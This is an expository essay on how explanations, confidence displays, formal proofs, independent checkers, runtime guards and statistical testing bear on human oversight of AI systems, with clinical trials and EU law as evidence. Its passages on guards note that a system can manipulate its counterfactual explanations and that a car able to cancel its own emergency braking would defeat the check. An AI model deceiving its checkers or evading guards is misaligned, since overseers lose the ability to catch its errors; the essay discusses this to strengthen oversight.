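Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. An explanation that merely makes people more willing to agree increases over-reliance, but it also raises their average accuracy when the system is more accurate than they are. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the gains in earlier studies that favoured explanations could have come about this way. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with an explained model, but the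 model alone scored 87.0%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. One group saw the model's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation, such as words highlighted by LIME or reasons written by an expert. On the beer reviews, unaided people were 82% accurate and the model 84%. People who saw the answer and its confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw LIME's highlights reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the answer and confidence score on any of the three tasks, even when an expert had written them.

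On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can cancel out in the average. The model was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of 2 percentage points on those would offset a loss of about 10 points on the other 8. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see no harm, but a safety supervisor is there to catch the cases where the model is wrong.

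Book reviews were an exception. When the model misjudged one, explanations raised participants' accuracy by 5%. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and the researchers suggest that seeing such clear mistakes taught participants to rely on the model less.

### Clinicians given bad advice

Crowd workers have little at stake, so evidence from professionals matters more for safety. In a randomised trial from April 2022 to January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the reason patients in written cases could not breathe properly. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. They then judged six cases with a model's prediction, three from a standard model and three from a model that researchers had systematically biased. About half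 the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

| Model | Change in accuracy with the prediction alone | Change with prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations offset about a fifth of the harm the biased model caused, but this improvement was not statistically significant. The 95% interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a useful benefit remains possible. Even so, the explanations did not make the biased model safe, because clinicians who saw them still did much worse than clinicians with no model.

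Experience only partly protects people from an AI system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Real products may err less often, which would give radiologists less reason for suspicion.

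Training did not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors reasoned significantly worse than those who received suggestions without them. Language models can write equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, so a reader may not be able to tell them apart from the reasons alone. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), 111 medical students received correct explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations lowered accuracy, and the correct ones did not significantly improve it. After misleading explanations, the students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

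Stated reasoning makes people who cannot check an answer more likely to accept it, whether or not it is correct. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared reasoning traces, summaries of them and explanations written after the answer, and found this effect for the traces and the later explanations.

### What the pooled studies show

Results vary between experiments, so Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined those on classification tasks from 27 articles. People given a model's predictions with explanations did better than people with no model by 0.52 standard deviations. They did better than people given only the predictions by 0.09 standard deviations, in a comparison that covered 7,706 participants. This means an average person with explanations would outperform about 54% of the people who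 had only the predictions, where 50% would mean no difference.

Even 0.09 may be too high. The advantage was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with the highest risk. It did not differ significantly between kinds of explanation (0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals).

Heat maps have a similarly mixed record. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies, found that they can improve performance but commonly have no effect or even make it worse. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attributions, such as heat maps, more often improved how clinicians felt about a system than how well they made decisions. Several studies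 of explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts reported gains in both.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), by Berger and colleagues, examines whether learning helps people work better with AI. It reanalyses 74 studies that compared a person using AI advice with whichever of the two did better alone. In most of the studies, participants completed one session and never found out whether their answers were right. When participants got explanations but no feedback on their answers, the person and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they got both, the person and AI together did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero.

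This is encouraging but weak evidence. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether they were right, and explanations still gave no benefit beyond the confidence score. Supervisors of safe systems also get little feedback on errors. If a system errs once in 1,000 cases and a supervisor handles 50 a day, an error comes up about once every 20 working days, and the supervisor learns from it only if someone reports the outcome.

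### When explanations helped

Explanations improved decisions in some experiments. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts chose which prediction tasks to delegate to an AI. Those who had first received an explanation of the AI's general logic judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more often and more effectively. This happened mainly when the explanation showed them that the AI's logic differed from their own. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found a benefit among lay readers of radiology reports. On some tasks where both the reader and the AI were initially wrong, the explanation of the AI's wrong prediction led readers to the right answer.

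The effect of an explanation also depends on its format and the user's expertise. *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) is a randomised experiment in which radiologists made 2,020 assessments. According to HealthManagement's *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. However, MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that in a 2026 study of skin diagnosis by Xu and colleagues, primary care providers did best with the prediction alone. Non-experts became more accurate, but largely by deferring to the AI, and they found vague explanations more convincing.

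Many of these results fit the view that an explanation helps when it lets a person check the answer, an argument *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) attributes to Fok and Weld. Suppose the support agent denies a refund because the order is 40 days old and the limit is 30. A supervisor can look up the order and the policy in a few seconds. A heat map that marks part of a lung shows a radiologist where to look but provides no fact that would confirm or refute the diagnosis. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), links to sources likewise reduced reliance on incorrect answers and increased it on correct ones. The paper cautions that broken or worthless links would presumably not help.

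Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which appears to cover the same skin study, reports that people, including physicians, deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view. A hospital could therefore ask doctors to record a diagnosis before the system shows its own, as the apartment experiment did with prices. This takes time that a driver in an emergency does not have. It may also reduce accuracy. *Justified or Just Convincing?* cites research in which measures that make people think before accepting advice reduced over-reliance without making their reliance more appropriate, which can happen if people also reject more good advice.

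### One explanation of an answer that might have been different

In all these experiments, people saw one answer to each case. A supervisor of a hosted language model must also consider that the same input could have produced another answer with another explanation. Suppose the support agent, which usually looks up the order, escalates a case and writes that the customer mentioned legal action. On another run, it might have looked up the order and written that it needed the delivery date. Each explanation supports the step the agent took, but neither would show the supervisor that the agent usually looks up the order.

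How much variation between runs matters depends on whether the supervisor can check the answer. If the records confirm that an order is past the refund limit, denying the refund follows the policy, even if the agent would rarely do so on other runs. If the agent's reason is false, the supervisor can reject the output without knowing what other runs would produce. But if the agent recommends escalation because the message "seems distressed", no record can settle whether it is right. The supervisor needs to know how often the agent would make the same judgment about that message, which a single explanation cannot show.

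Running the system a second time takes little effort and can expose a contradiction. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* identifies inconsistencies as cues to unreliability and attributes some of them to variation between runs. An interface that shows only one answer removes this cue.

### Showing confidence or the spread of answers

Designers can instead show how uncertain a system is. A confidence score is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that answers with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The raw scores in Bansal and colleagues' study were poorly calibrated, so the researchers corrected them using separate data. In each set of 50 reviews, the half with the lower scores then contained 7 of the model's 8 mistakes. A supervisor with time to check only 25 reviews would do much better to check that half than to pick at random. The eighth mistake had a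 high score, and nothing on the screen would have drawn attention to it.

When answers vary, the system can also generate several and show how much they agree. The table assumes that a question has two possible answers and that the system responds to it five times independently.

| Chance that a single answer is right | All five agree and are right | All five agree and are wrong | The answers disagree |
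|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95.1% | almost never | 4.9% |
| 70% | 16.8% | 0.2% | 83.0% |
| 2% | almost never | 90.4% | 9.6% |

Disagreement between answers is a good warning for the question in the middle row, where a single answer would be wrong 30% of the time and still come with a reason. It doesn't help with the question in the last row, which the system almost always gets wrong. Five matching answers there would make a supervisor more confident in the mistake, and only outside evidence, such as a source or a second instrument, could correct it.

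A frozen detector on fixed hardware always gives the same answer to the same input, so rerunning it doesn't reveal uncertainty. Developers can instead train several versions and show where they disagree. Such a disagreement helped Jia and colleagues decide which patients to exclude from their ventilator data. Running several large models at once may take too much computing power for a car, and versions trained on the same data will make many of the same mistakes.

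Uncertainty displays also need testing on people. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial of whether physicians accept fewer wrong recommendations from ChatGPT when they see its baseline accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Developers can check a confidence display's calibration on labelled cases before anyone relies on it, which is a clear advantage over explanations. A person still has to make the decision, however, so an automatic guard may have to act instead when seconds count.

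### What European courts already require

The law gives people affected by automated decisions a right to reasons, whether or not those reasons help anyone supervise the system. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The firm told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it gave her suggested that she was creditworthy.

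In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. The explanation must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, so that the person can contest the result. A company cannot refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that its system is complicated. If it claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

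The court added that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A lender with an interpretable model therefore cannot comply just by publishing its formula. But the court said it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which meets the duty better than other post-hoc methods because it is exact. LIME weights describe an approximation, so they fit poorly with the words "actually applied". The refused German applicant, whose main reasons changed from one SHAP run to the next, could fairly ask which reasons the lender would defend in court.

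Random outputs also make decisions harder to explain. Suppose a lender used a hosted language model that refused the same application in 30 runs out of 100. The applicant could have received a different result with the same data. To explain the refusal honestly, the lender would have to disclose this, and it might be the applicant's best ground for a challenge. A counterfactual would then have to describe how a change in income alters the chance of refusal, which the lender could estimate only from many runs.

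### The duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reported that the EU had delayed them. The change took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for credit, employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety laws.

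| Article | What it asks | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Organisations that use the system can interpret its output and use it properly | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 in products |
| 14 | People can oversee the system effectively and override it | The same dates |
| 86 | People affected by certain decisions can get an explanation | Formally 2 August 2026, but uncertain in practice |

Developers can meet most of Article 13 of the EU AI Act without explaining individual outputs. It requires instructions that state a system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it may fail, and developers can measure the last two. Explanation methods are relevant where the instructions describe tools for interpreting the output. A developer who includes heat maps should also report how often they reveal planted faults, because users will otherwise assume the maps always do. For a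 language model, the instructions should state how much answers vary between runs.

Article 14 is harder to meet. It requires that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly and decide to disregard it. An override button is easy to provide, but the experiments give little reason to expect explanations to make people press it at the right moments, and in some of them people became less likely to do so. A developer could test this directly by hiding known errors among ordinary cases and counting how many of the errors overseers catch with and without explanations, under realistic time pressure. If the explanations do not raise that count, they add nothing to the evidence of effective oversight, even if overseers like them.

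Article 86 gives a person the right to ask an organisation what role a high-risk system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike the GDPR right in CK's case, it does not require the decision to be solely automated. It covers the uses the Act lists as high-risk, except critical infrastructure, so it does not cover a system that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. The article is outside the chapter that contains Articles 13 and 14, and the date it was originally due to apply has passed. But it applies only to high-risk systems, whose main rules do not yet apply, so lawyers can dispute whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

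An organisation can usually describe the system's role, for example by saying that a model produced a score and a loan officer made the decision. The main elements of the decision are harder to state if the officer relied on an opaque score. A counterfactual can show what would have changed the score, but not whether the officer would have decided differently without the score. To find out, the organisation would need a record of what the officer thought before seeing it.

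## Guarantees from proofs, independent checks and guards

An explanation does not reliably help a supervisor catch a system's errors, so engineers also need assurance that does not depend on a person noticing a bad output in time. A guarantee can provide this. It consists of a property, the range of conditions under which the property holds, and either a proof or a measured limit on how often it fails. "The alarm sounds whenever an obstacle is less than two seconds away, at speeds up to 130 kilometres an hour" gives a property and a range, and an engineer who can read the two-second rule in the code can supply the proof. "The detector is 99% accurate" is not a guarantee, because it leaves out the conditions and the evidence.

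### Features that provably settle an output

A set of input features is sufficient if the model's output cannot change while those features keep their values, whatever values the other features take within a stated range. A formal explanation is a set of features with a proof that it is sufficient. The proof concerns only the class that the model outputs (*Beyond Explaining Predictions*, 2026), so a wrong diagnosis can have a valid formal explanation.

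Suppose a car brakes if the driver presses the pedal, or if the radar and the camera both report an obstacle. The system also records whether the road is wet, but the rule ignores this. In the case to explain, all four inputs are on and the car brakes. A solver is a program that either finds values that satisfy a logical formula or proves that none exist. Engineers write the rule as a formula, hold a candidate set of inputs on, let the others vary, and use the solver to look for a case where the car does not brake. If no such case exists, the set is sufficient for braking.

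To find the smallest sufficient set, the search learns from each failure and next tries a smallest set that meets every condition so far:

| Features held on | A case in which the car does not brake | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pedal and radar off | Every sufficient set includes the pedal or the radar |
| Radar | Pedal and camera off | Every sufficient set includes the pedal or the camera |
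| Pedal | None exists | The pedal alone is sufficient |

*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) applies this strategy to neural networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler search, which starts with every feature and tries to drop them one at a time. If it tries the pedal first, it drops the pedal, because the radar and camera still force the car to brake. It then has to keep both sensors, although the pedal alone would have been enough. The search also has to check again after every removal, because it can drop either the pedal or the radar, but not both.

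For a neural network, a verifier takes the place of the solver. One kind calculates lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value. Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that scores 15 for one class and 46 for another when its three inputs are 0, 1 and 1. If the last two inputs stay at 1 and the first varies between 0 and 1, a neuron that computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ must lie between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through the network gives scores of 15 to 22 for the first class and 46 to 55 for the second. These ranges do not overlap, so the last two inputs are sufficient. In larger networks the calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones, so the verifier may fail to certify a sufficient set, but it never certifies an insufficient one.

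La Malfa and colleagues used verifiers to compute optimal robust explanations for networks that classify text as positive or negative. Each explanation is a set of words from the text. It is robust if the network's classification stays the same under every change to the other words within a stated range. The user assigns each word a weight, and a robust explanation is optimal if no other has a lower total weight. With equal weights, the optimal explanation is the shortest.

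The stated range has to be narrow. The network represents each word as a list of numbers. When the researchers let those numbers shift by 0.1 in the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the shortest explanation was already the whole review. They therefore also tried a range that covers only the words closest in meaning to each original word.

The same search can test a decision for bias. An auditor looks for a robust explanation that leaves out words that should not matter, such as a director's name. Such an explanation exists exactly when no change to those words within the range can alter the verdict on that text. Falconmore (2022), in *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety*, found that a network's verdict on a review of the film *Frida* had no robust explanation without people's names. The test detects only direct use of the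 words, so it would miss a network that relies on a harmless-looking substitute for them.

### How far the proofs reach

The time needed to compute the proofs rises steeply with the size of the network. Bassan and colleagues note that each check on a network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and that the one-at-a-time search needs a check for every feature. With some ranges, Falconmore's search on 50-word texts had not finished after two hours. Exact formal explanations are quickest to compute for interpretable models, where people need them least. According to *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), they are quick to compute for decision trees and lists but not, in general, for large collections of trees.

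Recent work has extended formal explanations to larger networks. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) certifies many pixels as irrelevant at once by bounding their joint effect. On a network that reads handwritten digits, the best earlier method took 57 seconds and fixed 160 of the 784 pixels on average, while *FAME* followed by an exact search took 34 seconds and fixed 114. On a network for traffic signs, *FAME* alone took 7 seconds, compared with 185 for the earlier method. The researchers also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a residual network, a deeper design. That network was small and sorted colour photographs into ten classes.

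In these tests each pixel could change by at most 5% of the brightness range for digits and 1% for traffic signs. A proof of this kind covers faint noise on the image of a stop sign, but not snow on the sign or a lorry in front of it, which are the cases that worry a safety engineer. A list of 114 pixels is also hard for a person to use. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) notes that formal explanations often contain more features than people can take in, and looks for simpler ones that hold with high probability instead of certainty.

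For some tasks, a sufficient explanation may not exist. When inputs vary in length, one complete input can be part of another with a different label, as "great" is part of "not great". Even the whole of a short text therefore does not always determine the label of every text that contains it. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) reports such conflicts in nine of ten datasets of texts, molecules and proteins. In one set of molecules, 14% were part of a larger molecule with a different label. Images of one size and tables with fixed columns do not have this problem, because no complete input can be part of another.

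Ordinary post-hoc explanations, such as SHAP rankings, can still help by setting the order in which a search tries features, which affects its speed and the size of the result. If the ranking misdescribes the model, the search may take longer or return a larger set, but the proof still holds. La Malfa and colleagues similarly take an unproven explanation from another method and add the fewest words that make it robust.

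### When an independent check is enough

Engineers can avoid analysing a network if they can check its output. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that it does not matter how a system arrived at a plan, design or piece of code if the result passes checks by well-assured, conventionally engineered verification tools.

The clearest case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person reading one line a minute without a break would need 32 years to read it. The next day,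 after several independent checks, the communities around Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Claude's weights are opaque, and another run might have produced a different proof or none, but neither fact affects the proof that Lean accepted. Mathematicians still have to trust the checking program and confirm that the formal statement at the top of the file expresses the conjecture they meant. An explanation is still useful because 17 million verified lines do not show a reader the idea that made the proof work. A mistaken explanation of that idea would mislead students but would not make the theorem false.

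Engineering checks usually establish less. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) describes an AI that writes a program to generate the shape of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. A conventional tool measures the shape and rejects any that breaks the written geometric rules. The guarantee covers only those rules, so an engineer has to judge whether the spar is adequate in other respects. The tool may reject some good designs without weakening the guarantee, but it must never accept one that breaks the rules.

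With such a check, variation between runs becomes useful. If one run in five produces an acceptable design, ten independent runs will include at least one 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and the check picks it out. The benefit depends on how reliable the check is. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) gives the chance that a check with error rate α admits at least one of n bad candidates as

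1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

A check that wrongly accepts 1% of bad designs, with independent errors, has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 bad designs. An engineer who keeps generating designs until one passes may therefore be selecting designs that the check wrongly accepts. The same work warns against waiving the check when the AI reports high confidence, because a system that always reported high confidence would never be checked.

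Many tasks have no such check. Bloomfield and Rushby give strategy in games and in the real world as an example, since nobody can reliably analyse a strategy before trying it. A design can also be too original for the tools, as a lopsided aeroplane might be for an aerodynamic simulator. The most important gap for safety is perception, where a checker that could tell whether a patch of pixels is a pedestrian would already be a pedestrian detector.

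An explanation can sometimes include details that ordinary code can check, such as the 40-day-old order and 30-day limit in the support agent's explanation. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a checker could reject loan decisions whose counterfactual explanations violate the lender's policy. They caution that a system can manipulate its counterfactuals, so this kind of check is better at exposing bad decisions than at confirming good ones.

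### Guards and what they can see

A runtime guard checks or overrides a system's output while it operates, so it has to deal only with the situations that occur and not with every possible one. Bloomfield and Rushby split an AI-driven vehicle into a part that perceives and a part that acts. Perception builds a map of the surroundings, with the road, other vehicles and pedestrians, and the acting part plans manoeuvres from it. They compare ways of guarding the vehicle, arranged here by what the guard relies on:

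| Protection | What it achieves |
|---|---|
| None | No assurance |
| A guard that checks manoeuvres against the AI's own map | No assurance, because the map may be wrong |
| The same guard with a map from a second AI perception system | Probably safer, but nobody has assured either map |
| The same guard with one map that two different perception systems build together | Weak assurance |
| A conventional backup with its own simple sensing | Assurance for the hazards it covers, through crude interventions |
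| The backup together with the guard and the shared map | The same assurance, with fewer emergency interventions |
| Several backups for different conditions, and an assured detector that chooses between them | The same assurance, with gentler interventions and fewer false alarms |

A guard inherits the errors of any map it shares with the system it checks. Suppose perception misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and the part that chooses actions makes a dangerous choice for one in 1,000 of the pedestrians on the map. Without a guard, about 11 encounters in 10,000 go wrong. A perfect guard using the same map prevents all the dangerous choices but still leaves one failure in 10,000, because it cannot detect pedestrians missing from the map.

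Errors in the map can be subtler than a missing object. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle, although its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unspecified object and a bicycle, and so never established a path for her. A guard that relied on the same predicted paths would not have predicted the collision. They suggest that a guard might instead draw a wide safety margin around any object, whatever its type.

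A separate backup can catch what perception misses. If perception misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the backup independently fails once in 1,000 demands, both fail for one pedestrian in 10 million. But if a tenth of the missed pedestrians are in conditions such as dense fog, where the backup fails too, the rate is about one in 100,000, a hundred times higher. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that two systems fail independently, so they base strong assurance on the conventional backup instead of multiplying two unassured failure rates.

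The property the backup enforces and the range of conditions it covers must be narrow enough to assure. This approach suits an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a block of airspace, because a conventional navigation system can detect the boundary and a conventional guidance system can turn the aircraft back. The guarantee does not cover collisions inside the boundary. Automatic emergency braking for cars is less complete, since frontal collisions are only one of many hazards. In tests, the American Automobile Association found that current systems do nothing against sideways collisions at junctions.

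A simple backup can also create a hazard or a nuisance when it intervenes, for instance by braking hard for a cardboard box. Nuclear power stations deal with this by using three layers. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and an assured shutdown system acts only if the other two fail to keep it there. The limitation system makes shutdowns rare and does not need strong assurance itself.

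The approach also suits the customer-support agent. Ordinary code can read the order date and block any decision that breaks the 30-day rule, even if the agent's wording varies between runs. A safety instruction to the agent's own language model would be weaker protection because it relies on the same interpretation of the message as the decision it is meant to check.

Explanations can help engineers find out why a guard keeps intervening. If a car's backup brakes often engage near one type of road sign, an attribution may suggest what the perception system confuses the sign with. But an explanation should not be a reason to relax the guard during operation. If a car could cancel its emergency braking by describing the obstacle as a cardboard box, the braking would no longer be an independent check on the car's perception.

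### Statistical tests of a system that varies

Even with a guard in place, engineers need to know how often the AI fails, because that determines how often the guard has to act. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that claims about machine learning should be stated as probabilities. They consider it neither necessary nor realistic in practice to prove that no nearby input can fool a network, since every application has some acceptable level of risk. Statistical testing lacks the certainty that a proof gives for a narrow range of inputs, but it provides a measured limit on the failure rate across the whole range of use.

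*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a camera system that must recognise German stop signs. The target is to miss fewer than 2 in 1,000, with 99.99% confidence. The example assumes 100,000 test images that each contain a stop sign. A system exactly at the limit would miss 200 on average, but a system passes only if it misses fewer than 149, because one worse than the limit could miss fewer than 200 by chance.

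That bound applies only to German roads, but a car may cross into France, or the authorities may redesign the sign. Nobody has tested the system under those conditions, so Kläs and colleagues assume it always fails there. If 0.05% of uses fall outside the tested range, the target failure rate within that range drops from 0.2% to about 0.15%, and the number of misses the test can allow falls to roughly 105.

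The method works for a system whose output varies, provided that each test uses a new input and one fresh run under real operating conditions. The measured rate then covers variation both between inputs and between runs. Repeating a few inputs many times only shows how the system behaves on those inputs. Suppose the support agent always mishandles 1% of messages. If a tester sends 100 messages 30 times each, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the 3,000 runs includes a message the agent mishandles. With 3,000 different messages, missing them all is practically impossible.

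The result holds only if testers draw the inputs at random from the mix that occurs in use, label them correctly, and test the version that people will use. Future inputs must also resemble past ones. A customer who rewords a request until the agent grants a refund breaks this last condition, because the test inputs did not come from someone searching for a weakness.

Testing alone cannot show the rate of one failure per billion hours that aviation regulators look for. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that this would take about 115,000 years of operation on a single system. Conventional software needs much less testing because engineers can also examine its design. If that makes them 95% confident that the software contains no faults, they can use a period without failures to predict a failure-free period ten times as long. They cannot get that confidence in a neural network because it is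 opaque.

Finding and repairing faults may not help much either. Bloomfield and Rushby, drawing on the safety engineer Philip Koopman, compare two systems that both fail once in a million uses. One has 100 faults that each appear once in 100 million uses, and the other has 100,000 faults that each appear once in 100 billion. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen all the faults in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second. Repairing the faults they have seen would therefore leave the second system almost as dangerous as before.

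Explanations help testers decide which conditions to sample separately. Suppose heat maps suggest that a pedestrian detector relies on the kerb, and 2% of frames in use come from car parks without one. If separate samples show that the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100 there and 1 in 10,000 elsewhere, the overall miss rate is 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.0001, or about 3 in 10,000, and about two-thirds of the misses occur in car parks. If the heat maps were wrong about the kerb, the car-park sample would show an ordinary miss rate, and the team would have lost only the time spent labelling the extra frames.
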